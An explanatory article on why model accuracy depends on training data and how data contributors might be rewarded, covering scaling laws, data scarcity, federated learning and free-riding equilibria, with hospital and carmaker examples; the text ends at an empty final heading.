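# Data sharing incentives in machine learning: why accuracy depends on data and how contributors can be rewarded

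## What data sharing in machine learning involves

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program learns a task from examples, called its training data. These examples are seldom all held in one place. Hospitals hold scans, carmakers hold recordings of journeys, and publishers hold archives of articles, and each paid to produce its data. Data sharing is any arrangement in which one party's data helps train a program that someone else uses. Researchers who work on incentives for data sharing study why people and firms would take part, and what rewards might persuade those who are reluctant. They use computer science to estimate how much a body of data improves a program, and economics to predict how people respond to rewards.

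Suppose three hospitals treat children born with rare heart defects. Each has few patients, since even a relatively common defect, tetralogy of Fallot, affects fewer than one in 2,000 newborns in the United States, according to Mendoza Bolivar and Satzer (2025) in *Essential Concepts in Artificial Intelligence*. The doctors want early warning that a child's heart is pumping weakly. An ultrasound scan shows this, but it requires a trained operator and a specialist to read it. A nurse can record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, in a few minutes, so a program that could detect the weakness from the ECG alone would let the hospitals check many more children. To train the program, the hospitals need ECGs paired with ultrasound findings from the same children, and none of them has many. Hospital A has a few hundred pairs, Hospital B has fewer, mostly from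 newborns, and Hospital C has hardly any because it opened its heart unit recently.

The hospitals' combined pairs might be enough. But A's director notices that A paid for most of the scans, yet C, which competes with A for patients, would get the same program. B's lawyers ask who would be responsible if a family's records leaked. C's head of cardiology, who had planned to pay for a hundred extra scans next year, wonders whether C still needs them now that A's are coming. These concerns are reasonable, but together they can stop a project that would give all three hospitals a better program.

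### Models, loss and accuracy

The program the hospitals want is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input (the ECG) and returns an output (the probability that the heart pumps weakly). The output depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that run into the billions in a large model. Training is the search for good parameter values. The training software runs the model on an example, compares the output with the label (the right answer, which a specialist supplied after reading the ultrasound), and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

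Loss is the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, so lower is better. Mendoza Bolivar and Satzer liken it to height in a landscape of hills and valleys, with training as the walk downhill. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right, which makes it easier to explain to a doctor. The two usually improve together, but models with the same accuracy can have different losses. If two models each misjudge one child in ten, the model that gave its wrong answers a probability of 99 per cent has, other things equal, a higher loss than the model that gave them a lower probability.

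Either number means little unless the model was tested on children whose records were not used to train it. A model trained on few examples can learn patterns that appear in them only by chance. If A happened to record most of its sickest children on one ageing ECG machine, the model may learn to recognise the machine, score very well on A's old records and fail on next month's patients. This is called overfitting, and Mendoza Bolivar and Satzer note that a common remedy is more training data of good quality. They also think it best to test a model on patients from a separate population, such as another medical centre, so B and C could provide A with test data as well as training data.

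However, no test is neutral. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe two private hospitals that combine their data to predict diabetes. One cares most about female patients and the other about young patients, so any mix of patients in the test will suit one hospital better than the other. If rewards depend on how much each contributor's data improved the model, the choice of test also affects the rewards.

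The language models behind chatbots learn in much the same way, except that nobody has to label the data. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the text itself contains the answer, so almost anything people write can serve as training data.

### How data reaches a model

The most direct way to share data is to hand it over. Hospitals A, B and C could each send copies of their records to a university, which would merge them and train one model on all of them. The university could then also check the records for errors and duplicates. Before sharing, hospital staff have to remove names and other identifying details and comply with national and institutional regulations. Once a hospital has shared a copy, it can do little to prevent further copies. Donations, open datasets and paid licences are mostly forms of direct sharing too, because the holder chooses to release the data.

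Federated learning leaves the records where they are. A coordinating server sends each hospital a copy of the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and sends back only the updated parameters, or the changes to them. The server combines these into a single model, usually by an average that gives larger datasets more weight, and sends it out for another round until training is complete. B's lawyers would find this easier to approve, but every hospital needs computers that can train the model, and differences between the sites in equipment and patients can still make the model worse. *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) describes an encrypted version in which the server can read the combined update but not any single participant's. This protects confidentiality but also hides who contributed what, which is awkward if the hospitals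 have agreed to reward one another by contribution.

Developers collected much of the data behind chatbots and image generators in a third way, using web scrapers, which are programs that copy web pages automatically and in bulk. The material included articles, photographs and software code that people had published for others to read or use. Developers often get it through an intermediary such as Common Crawl, whose collection of billions of web pages has supplied many other training datasets. The person who wrote a page and the firm that trained on it may never have any contact. A website can post a machine-readable notice against scraping, but Constantin and colleagues point out that the notice only states a preference and does not stop a developer who ignores it.

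The OECD policy paper *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training* also lists as data sources what people type into chatbots and what companies observe about them as they use a service. Many of these people probably do not realise that they are sharing data.

### The parties and what they want

A contributor is a person or organisation whose data is used to train a model, with or without their permission. The three hospitals are contributors, as is a novelist whose books a developer has scraped. Contributors want to recover what the data cost them, keep some say over its use, and receive a return that reflects their part in the result. The best-known way to calculate that part is the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. The return need not be money. Sim and colleagues argue that a hospital mainly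 wants better predictions for its patients, and that there may be no obvious source of cash to pay it with. Patients also have rights over their medical records, so a hospital can contribute only what the law or the patients' consent allows.

The pool operator runs the shared dataset or coordinates the joint training, sets the terms and distributes the rewards. It might be a university, a government agency or a company that runs a data marketplace. The operator needs enough contributors to make the pool worth joining, and they must trust it to keep its word. Sim and colleagues assume a central party that everyone trusts and suggest that existing data-sharing platforms could fill the role. For competing hospitals, finding such a party may be a large part of the work.

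The model developer trains the model. Developers want data that is plentiful, varied, accurate and cheap, and they want to be sure they can use it lawfully. In a licensing deal they may also ask for exclusive access, which is hard to reconcile with pooling data.

The buyer pays for the data or for the use of a finished model. In the hospitals' case, the buyer could be a manufacturer that wants to build the model into its ECG machines. Buyers want evidence of quality before they pay, but contributors are reluctant to provide much, since a buyer who has seen the whole dataset may no longer need to buy it.

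One organisation often fills several of these roles and has the interests that go with each. Hospital A contributes records and also wants to use the model. A social media company may collect its users' posts, train a model on them and sell the same posts to another developer, while the users have little part in the deal.

### Producing data and releasing it

An incentive can affect two separate decisions, whether to produce data and whether to release it. Producing data means creating a record that would not otherwise exist, by performing the scan and paying the specialist to read it. Releasing data means letting others train on an existing record. C's head of cardiology is deciding whether to produce data, while A's director and B's lawyers are deciding whether to release it.

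The cost of producing data grows with the number of records, so twice as many scans cost roughly twice as much. Releasing data requires legal work and the removal of identities, and it may lead to a leak or help a competitor. Much of this burden is the same for a hundred records as for a thousand. A hospital could therefore be willing to release a large archive it has already paid for but unwilling to add a single scan to it, or willing to add scans but unwilling to release the archive.

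A policy can increase the sharing of existing data while reducing the collection of new data. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, imagine a law that requires makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data with each other. The law would release a great deal of existing data, but new recordings require drivers on the road, and a company that can count on its rivals' recordings may send out fewer drivers. Proposals for rewarding contributors also differ in which decision they address. Sim and colleagues begin with parties that already own their data, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues let each participant choose how much to generate and judge a scheme by the total, so success on one of these problems is weak evidence of success on the other.

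The two decisions are harder to separate for published work, because a newspaper that puts an article on the open web releases it to readers and scrapers at the same time. A newspaper that objects to scraping can withhold its articles by moving them behind a paywall, where subscribers can still read them, or it can commission fewer articles, which leaves less for anyone to read or train on.

### Terms from economics

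A good is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast data, which is non-rival, with goods that are used up, such as a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time. Hospitals A, B and C can all train models on A's recordings without using them up, and this is the basic economic case for sharing them. Sharing may still harm A, because C's better model may attract A's patients.

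The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good as both non-rival and non-excludable, which means that nobody can keep others from using it. The hospitals' model would come close to this if they posted it on an open website, but that would invite free-riding, in which people use a pooled model while contributing little or nothing to it. If the hospitals restricted the model to members with a password, it would be what economists call a club good, which is still non-rival but closed to outsiders. Jones and Tonetti observe that data is easy to transmit but also easy to encrypt, so whether it becomes a public good or a club good is largely a matter of choice. This choice affects how contributors can be rewarded, because a pool can offer access as a reward only if it can exclude people.

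A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns contributions into rewards. The wider idea comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, 2007). For the hospitals, the rule might be that the operator trains a joint model for all three only if each sends at least a hundred recordings. Designing a good rule is difficult partly because each hospital knows things the operator does not, such as what a scan costs it, and may misreport them if it benefits from doing so.

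An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. Under the hundred-recording rule, all three hospitals contributing is an equilibrium if each values the joint model above the cost of its recordings, because a hospital that dropped out would lose the model. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, since A gains nothing from contributing its recordings while B and C stay out. Announcing the rule does not determine which equilibrium the hospitals will reach.

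Individual rationality is the condition that nobody is worse off for taking part than for working alone. It is likely to be hardest to meet for Hospital A, which has enough recordings to train a passable model by itself. A rule that gave A a weaker model than that would drive it out of the pool, and most of the data would go with it. Sim and colleagues and Karimireddy and colleagues both require that the model a participant receives be at least as good as the one it could have trained from its own data. Neither version accounts for the effect of a stronger competitor. A could receive a better model and still lose patients to C if C's model improved by far more, and a director who expects this may well decide not to share A's recordings.

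## How model accuracy depends on the amount of training data

How much Hospital A gains from Hospital B's recordings depends on how much a model improves with more training data. A learning curve shows how a model's accuracy or loss changes with the amount of training data. The curve flattens as data is added. The first few hundred recordings usually help a great deal and the ten-thousandth hardly at all, so a pool operator cannot assign a fixed value to a contribution.

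### Why more examples reduce error

Overfitting is less likely with more examples, because a poor function can fit a few examples by luck but seldom fits many. Luck matters less over many examples, just as the share of heads settles near one half over many coin tosses. The typical error in that share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

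Statistical learning theory turns this into a guarantee about accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues use a simplified version of it in their analysis of data sharing:

accuracy ≥ a_opt − 2√(k/m)

Here m is the number of examples, a_opt is the accuracy of the best function the model could represent, and k is the difficulty of the task, formally measured by how flexible the set of candidate functions is. A more flexible set has more functions that could fit the examples by chance, so it takes more examples to rule them out. The table gives the guaranteed accuracy when a_opt is 95 per cent.

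| Examples (m) | Easier task (k = 10) | Harder task (k = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.8% | no guarantee |
| 400 | 63.4% | 31.8% |
| 1,600 | 79.2% | 63.4% |
| 6,400 | 87.1% | 79.2% |
| 25,600 | 91.0% | 87.1% |

Each fourfold increase in examples halves the gap to 95 per cent accuracy. On the easier task, the first 300 extra examples add almost 32 percentage points, while the last 19,200 add about four. A task that is four times as hard needs four times as many examples for the same guarantee, and 100 examples are too few to guarantee any accuracy on it, a position a small hospital could be in. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a model may have no practical value until it is accurate enough to pass safety regulation, so datasets that are useless on their own can become useful when pooled.

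The formula gives a lower bound on accuracy, which real models often exceed. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from the population on which the hospitals will use the model. B's recordings, which come mostly from newborns, would not satisfy this assumption if the model were for school-age children.

### The scaling law for language models

For language models, researchers measure the learning curve by experiment. They count text in tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

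L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since text is partly unpredictable (a sentence that begins "The patient was" could continue in many ways). A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. The square-root rule above, the theoretical best case for the data term, corresponds to a β of one half. The measured β was 0.28, so language models improve more slowly with extra text than the square-root rule would give.

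The original constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. They also found that rounding the data exponent to 0.28 had made the predictions even worse. The table compares the unrounded original fit with the new one and shows what each implies for a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

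| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Share of the data term that doubling the data removes | 18% | 22% |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Fall in loss if the data then doubles | 0.025 | 0.017 |

Doubling D divides the data term by 2^β, whatever the starting point. The original fit has the lower exponent, but it implies a larger absolute gain from doubling because its data term is larger. The newer fit is probably the better guide because it implies that a developer with a fixed computing budget should use about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other experiments in the original paper. The original fit implies about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed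 the original paper's main advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion.

On either fit, doubling the training data from 1.4 trillion tokens reduces the total loss by little more than one per cent, but small differences in loss can correspond to noticeable differences in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much computing as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and did better on a large range of tasks. Most of the largest models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their developers should have used the same computing to train smaller models on more data.

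### Training on the same data more than once

The scaling law assumes that every token is new. A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again, and each complete pass through it is an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained some 400 models to find out what repetition is worth. They replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

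D_eff = U + U × h × (1 − e^(−R/h))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and h is a constant estimated at about 15. For a developer with 100 billion unique tokens, four passes are worth 372 billion fresh tokens, close to the 400 billion processed. Sixteen passes are worth about 1,050 billion, and no number of passes is worth more than 1,600 billion. In one experiment, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of the same model after a single pass over 178 billion. The developer could have left out three quarters of the text with little effect on the loss, which weakens the position of contributors hoping to be paid for it.

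Heavy repetition can make a model worse because it starts to memorise its training text, as happened with some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models, but the formula only allows the benefit of repetition to level off. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore kept the original scaling law, counted repeated tokens as new, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats, and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token. The penalty grows with N/U because a large model can memorise a small dataset more easily. They fitted the law to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. In the version that matched the results best, which has four fitted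 constants, each further repeat does more damage than the one before.

They then used each of three laws to choose a model size and number of epochs for the same text and computing budget, and trained the resulting models. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens at the larger of two budgets. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

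| Scaling law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

At half that budget the advantage was much smaller (18.48 against 18.95 and 18.65), so the choice of law matters most when computing is plentiful and text is scarce.

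Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to train smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants that the older analysis had taken from another team's experiments. Those constants explained 71 per cent of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch models. Constants refitted to the same models explained 99 per cent, and with them the two analyses agreed. The finding that four epochs do almost no harm can still hold, because the model in that experiment had only 0.2 parameters per unique token. Repeating data does far more harm to a model like the 2.2-billion-parameter one in the table, which had 4.4 parameters per unique token.

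Developers can reduce the penalty with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. This makes memorising harder. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the constant P fell by about 70 per cent. Strong weight decay made models worse when all the text was new, but with 500 million unique tokens and a large computing budget it lowered perplexity from 18.16 to 16.63. All these models are small by commercial standards, and Lovelace and colleagues caution that their constants may not hold at the largest scales.

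Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, treated computing as unlimited, tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay for each model, and measured the lowest loss that a given amount of unique text allowed. The original scaling law adds separate terms for model size and data, which implies that a shortage of text raises the loss of small and large models equally. In their experiments, the shortage raised the loss of larger models more. Their law, SoftQ, links model size and data, and it predicted results better than the laws of Hoffmann and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues, including on another team's data. *Skaling* (2026) also links model size and data. On one large collection of training runs, its error in predicting the effect of larger datasets was less than half that of the original law (0.88 against 1.98).

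SoftQ describes the best result that a body of text allows, while the overfitting penalty describes the effect of training for a particular number of epochs. Both imply that scarce data hurts large models more than small ones. If that holds at commercial scale, the same archive is worth more to a developer with a larger model, so it would help a contributor to know who the buyer is before naming a price.

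### The marginal value of data

The marginal value of data is the improvement from adding one more unit to the data already there. On the easier task in the first table, a hundred extra recordings raise the guaranteed accuracy by about 18.5 percentage points for a hospital that has 100, and by about half a point for a hospital that has 1,600. A hospital that already has many recordings therefore gains less from data shared by others.

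The same calculation can be done for language models. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, an additional token lowers the loss by about one twenty-third as much when the dataset is ten times as large. Adding a novel of 100,000 words, or about 125,000 tokens, to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would lower the loss by roughly 2.5 billionths. The developer would lose almost nothing if one novelist withdrew a book, but would notice if half of all writers did the same.

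These calculations treat all tokens or recordings as interchangeable, which is often badly wrong. A second copy of a recording adds much less than the first. If Hospital A's 1,600 recordings all come from school-age children, a hundred recordings of newborns from Hospital B could improve the model's results for newborns more than another thousand from Hospital A. In *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, a survey of methods for choosing training data, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that training collections are highly redundant and that the best selection depends on the task and the budget. Data relevant to the task matters most when the model will face cases unlike its training data, and difficult examples matter most when the budget is large.

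One kind of data can also make up for a shortage of another. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to a limited supply of English text could have the same effect as doubling the text, even on tests that involved no code.

How much additional data helps also depends heavily on its language. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of the world's web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). Muennighoff and colleagues consider 100 million tokens a realistic supply for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering one large web collection. Eight hundred novels would double that supply but would make no measurable difference in English.

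Specialist judgement can also matter more than the volume of data. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a project at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to find patients with HER2-positive cancer for clinical trials. Experts wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, and the data company Snorkel AI used 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand to test and refine the labelling. The finished model was 93 per cent accurate. The article does not compare it with a model built without the experts' records, so it is unclear exactly how much they contributed, but 3,200 records is very little data compared with what a chatbot is trained on.

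### How much human text is left

Rewards for contributors would have little purpose if developers already had all the data they could use. For language models, the best-known evidence of a coming shortage is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). It estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes poor-quality text and allows for repeated use. If datasets kept growing as they had, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80 per cent interval). They could run out sooner if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, which many do because small models are cheaper to run.

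In 2022, the forecasters had estimated that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised that estimate after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and scientific papers, and that developers could safely train on the same text more than once. The first finding multiplied the estimated stock of text by five, and the second multiplied it by another two to five. Another unexpected finding could delay the date again.

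The forecast period has now begun. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion a year later, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for its latest model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is about a tenth of the central estimate of the stock of public text, but the estimate counts repeated use of the same text and DeepSeek's figure is only the size of its collection. Without repetition, the stock would be between 60 trillion and 150 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's collection would equal a fifth to a half of it. One or two more doublings could exhaust the stock. Developers of the strongest closed models seldom publish such figures and may be closer to the limit.

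*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) is more pessimistic. It estimates that the next generation of models will need ten times as much data as current models, and that the available text will cover only about 10 per cent of the ideal amount. This assumes that current datasets contain nearly all the available text. If they contain only half to a fifth of it, coverage would be 20 to 50 per cent, still a serious shortage.

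New writing on the web may not provide enough good training text. Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, though, and Pew warns that these are not a random sample of the web. People have also begun to post less on some of the sites that developers relied on. AI companies are now buying used books in single orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. This suggests that the web no longer supplies enough good text.

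The estimate by Villalobos and colleagues excludes private data, such as instant messages, because using it raises legal difficulties and competing companies hold it. A workable system of rewards might increase the supply by making some of this existing data available.

### Substitutes for human data

A developer can also get more out of existing data. Xu and colleagues hid random tokens in the training text and trained the model on both the altered and original versions. They estimate that this was worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that learn to fill in hidden words in any order instead of predicting the next one. They calculate that such a model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before it got worse. This extrapolates far beyond their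 experiments, which used at most 260 billion tokens. With a single pass, these models also need two to five times as much data as ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary models roughly matched them once both had strong weight decay, so much of the apparent advantage came from comparing them with badly tuned ordinary models.

Such methods reduce the value of new contributions less than one might expect. If a technique makes every token count as 1.3 tokens, the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues implies that the next token is worth about 9 per cent less than before. Even a technique that made every token count as four would lower the next token's value by only about 40 per cent.

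Synthetic data, which a model or another program generates, could in principle replace contributions. One common method is to rewrite human text. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes how the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, had factual passages rephrased and mathematical texts turned into study notes. Rewriting varies the wording of text that would otherwise be repeated in training, but the facts still come from whoever wrote the original. Training each new model on the output of earlier ones also risks "model collapse", in which errors accumulate from one generation to the next.

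Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks depends less on human text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. People don't have to write solutions, though they may still have to supply the problems and the checks. This works well for mathematics and software, where a program can verify a proof or run a test. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had proved reliable only in narrow fields such as these. Since then, developers have extended the approach to longer tasks that involve software tools. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes generating such tasks on a large scale, then using reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. DeepSeek included records of similar tasks in the training of its latest model.

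So far, these methods have supplemented human text more than they have replaced it. Kimi K2's developers first trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, some of them rewritten. DeepSeek added the new kinds of data but also assembled a larger and more varied collection than before, seeking out scientific papers, long documents and material from different cultures.

Real data is hardest to replace where the answer has to come from a measurement. According to 姚, Mecka AI, a company that supplies data for humanoid robots, recruits people to wear motion sensors while they make coffee or repair machines, because robots need detailed records of real human movement. The three hospitals also need real measurements. A program could generate thousands of realistic ECGs, but it could label them only from patterns it had learned from existing ECGs and ultrasound findings. If those included few newborns, the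 hospitals would still need someone to scan more newborns.

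## Why a freely shared model leads participants to free-ride

Each hospital would rather have another hospital pay for the extra scans of newborns. Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) point out in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* that full sharing makes the best use of existing data but encourages free-riding when participants decide how much to collect. Karimireddy and colleagues found that, under simple assumptions, sharing the model with everyone leaves each participant with a model based on no more data than the participant with the lowest collection costs would have gathered alone.

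### How much a participant collects alone

In their model, each participant wants accuracy and pays a fixed cost, c, for every data point. Both are measured on one scale, where 1 is the value of a model that is always right. A participant that works alone with m data points ends up with

a(m) − c × m

where a(m) = a_opt − 2√(k/m) is the guaranteed accuracy from the learning curve, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. One more data point raises accuracy by about √k / m^(3/2), which shrinks as m grows. The participant should keep collecting while this gain exceeds c and stop when the two are equal:

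√k / m^(3/2) = c, so m* = k^(1/3) × c^(−2/3)

A participant whose data points cost eight times as much collects a quarter as many. If the task is eight times as hard, the participant collects twice as many, provided the project is still worth doing.

In an example with k = 1 and a_opt = 95 per cent, ten carmakers each need driving recordings. A perfect model would be worth $10 million to each of them and a recording costs $10, so c is 0.000001. One carmaker's cost per recording is a fraction of a cent lower than the others'. Working alone, each carmaker collects 10,000 recordings for $100,000 and gets a model with 93 per cent accuracy. It stops there because the next recording would add slightly less than $10 worth of accuracy.

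### Why sharing does not enlarge the pool

Suppose that a pool operator trains one model on everybody's recordings and gives it to all ten carmakers, whatever they contributed. The value of another recording to a carmaker then depends only on how many are already in the pool, not on who collected them. Each carmaker would therefore stop collecting once the pool held as many recordings as it would have collected alone. That number is highest for the carmaker with the lowest cost.

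If the pool has fewer than 10,000 recordings, the carmaker with the lowest collection cost gains by adding more. Once the pool reaches 10,000, every other carmaker has more data than it would have paid for. Each recording it makes costs it more than the benefit it gains, so it cuts back until it collects nothing. In the only equilibrium, the carmaker with the lowest cost collects all 10,000 recordings and the other nine collect none. If all ten had the same cost, they could divide the work in any way, but the total would still be 10,000.

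A planner maximizing the ten carmakers' combined benefit would count each recording's value ten times, once for each carmaker that uses it. The planner would stop collecting recordings when 10 / m^(3/2) = c, at about 46,400.

| | Each works alone | Free sharing | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings collected in total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 46,400 |
| Recordings behind each model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 46,400 |
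| Guaranteed accuracy | 93.0% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Total cost of collection | $1.0 million | $0.1 million | $0.46 million |
| Total benefit after costs | $92.0 million | $92.9 million | $93.6 million |

Karimireddy and colleagues call this free-riding catastrophic. The word fits if the aim is to have more data, since the industry collects 90 per cent less than before and nobody's model improves. But free sharing still brings the carmakers $0.9 million of the $1.6 million that perfect cooperation would bring, all of it saved by not collecting similar recordings ten times over. The saving goes to the nine that stop collecting, while the carmaker with the lowest collection costs spends as much as before. The case for calling the outcome a failure is stronger when people outside the group also benefit from the data. Safer cars protect pedestrians, and the table leaves out that benefit, so the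 best amount of data for society is probably above 46,400.

### Projects that nobody would start alone

Pooling seems most useful when a task is too expensive for any one participant. Two limits determine when that is so. Accuracy rises above zero only when 2√(k/m) is less than a_opt, so a participant needs more than 4k/a_opt² data points before it gains anything. At the best amount, m*, the participant is left with a_opt − 3(kc)^(1/3). This is positive only if c is below a_opt³/(27k). (Karimireddy and colleagues' paper misprints these limits as 4a_opt²/k and a_opt³/(3k).)

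For the three hospitals, suppose that k is 40, a_opt is again 95 per cent, a perfect model is worth $1 million to each, and a recording with its ultrasound costs $1,000. A hospital needs at least 178 recordings to guarantee any accuracy, and working alone is worthwhile only if a recording costs less than $794. At $1,000, a hospital collecting alone would do best with 342 recordings, but it would spend $342,000 on a model worth $266,000, so it doesn't start. If each hospital collected 237 recordings and they pooled them, they would have 711 in total, and each would spend $237,000 on a model worth $476,000.

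Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that such a project remains impossible under free sharing, because if nobody would collect data alone, the participant with the lowest cost collects nothing and neither does anyone else. This is correct when one hospital's cost is strictly the lowest. If the costs are exactly equal, there is another equilibrium in which each hospital collects 114 recordings. A hospital that stopped collecting would save $114,000, but its model would be worth $154,000 less, so all three continue.

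This equilibrium is fragile. If Hospital A's recordings cost $990 and the others' still cost $1,000, A wants a slightly larger pool than B and C do. A adds recordings, B and C cut back because the pool is now bigger than they want, and A adds more to compensate. Eventually A would be paying for so much of the pool that it would do better to give up. Real directors may not react to a one per cent difference in cost, so three hospitals with similar costs might keep such a project going for some time, but they would still collect less than half of what would be best for them.

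### Different data, costs and values

The theorem treats every data point as equally useful to everyone. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, drop this assumption and give each pair of participants a weight for how useful one's data is to the other. Suppose each of the ten carmakers finds another's recording half as useful as its own, because their cars carry different cameras. Each then collects about 1,800 recordings, and the total rises from 10,000 to about 18,200. Each still stops collecting once its own recordings and everyone else's, counted at half value, add up to 10,000. More carmakers contribute, but none gets a better model than it would have had alone.

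Differences between participants' data can also make the burden more uneven. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (2023) gives an example in which these differences lead one participant to contribute nothing at equilibrium.

Paying for contributions can counter free-riding, but it can also lead participants to collect too much data or still too little. Alkarmi and colleagues studied a rule that gives each participant a total benefit equal to its Shapley value. When all participants contribute something but none has reached its limit, at least one collects more than the planner would want. The Shapley value partly rewards data for what it would have added to smaller pools, where each data point matters more.

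Another assumption is that the participant with the lowest costs can collect unlimited data at a constant cost, but a hospital, for example, has only so many patients. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, studied organisations that each have a limited dataset and decide how much of it to use, given their computing costs. At equilibrium, those that value accuracy most relative to their costs train on all their data, at most one trains on part of its data, and the rest free-ride. If each carmaker could make no more than 3,000 recordings, three would contribute 3,000 each, a fourth about 1,000, and the other six nothing. The pool would still hold about 10,000 recordings, but no carmaker could have collected that many alone. Sharing would raise every carmaker's accuracy from 91.3 to 93 per cent. Free sharing is therefore more useful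 to participants with small datasets than the original theorem suggests.

How much participants care about accuracy also matters after training. Some developers let people withdraw their data through machine unlearning, which removes the data's influence from a trained model. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) treats leaving one's data in as a voluntary contribution. A person who withdraws gains privacy and can hope that enough others stay to keep the model accurate. Those who care least about accuracy have the most reason to withdraw.

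### Hidden costs and thresholds

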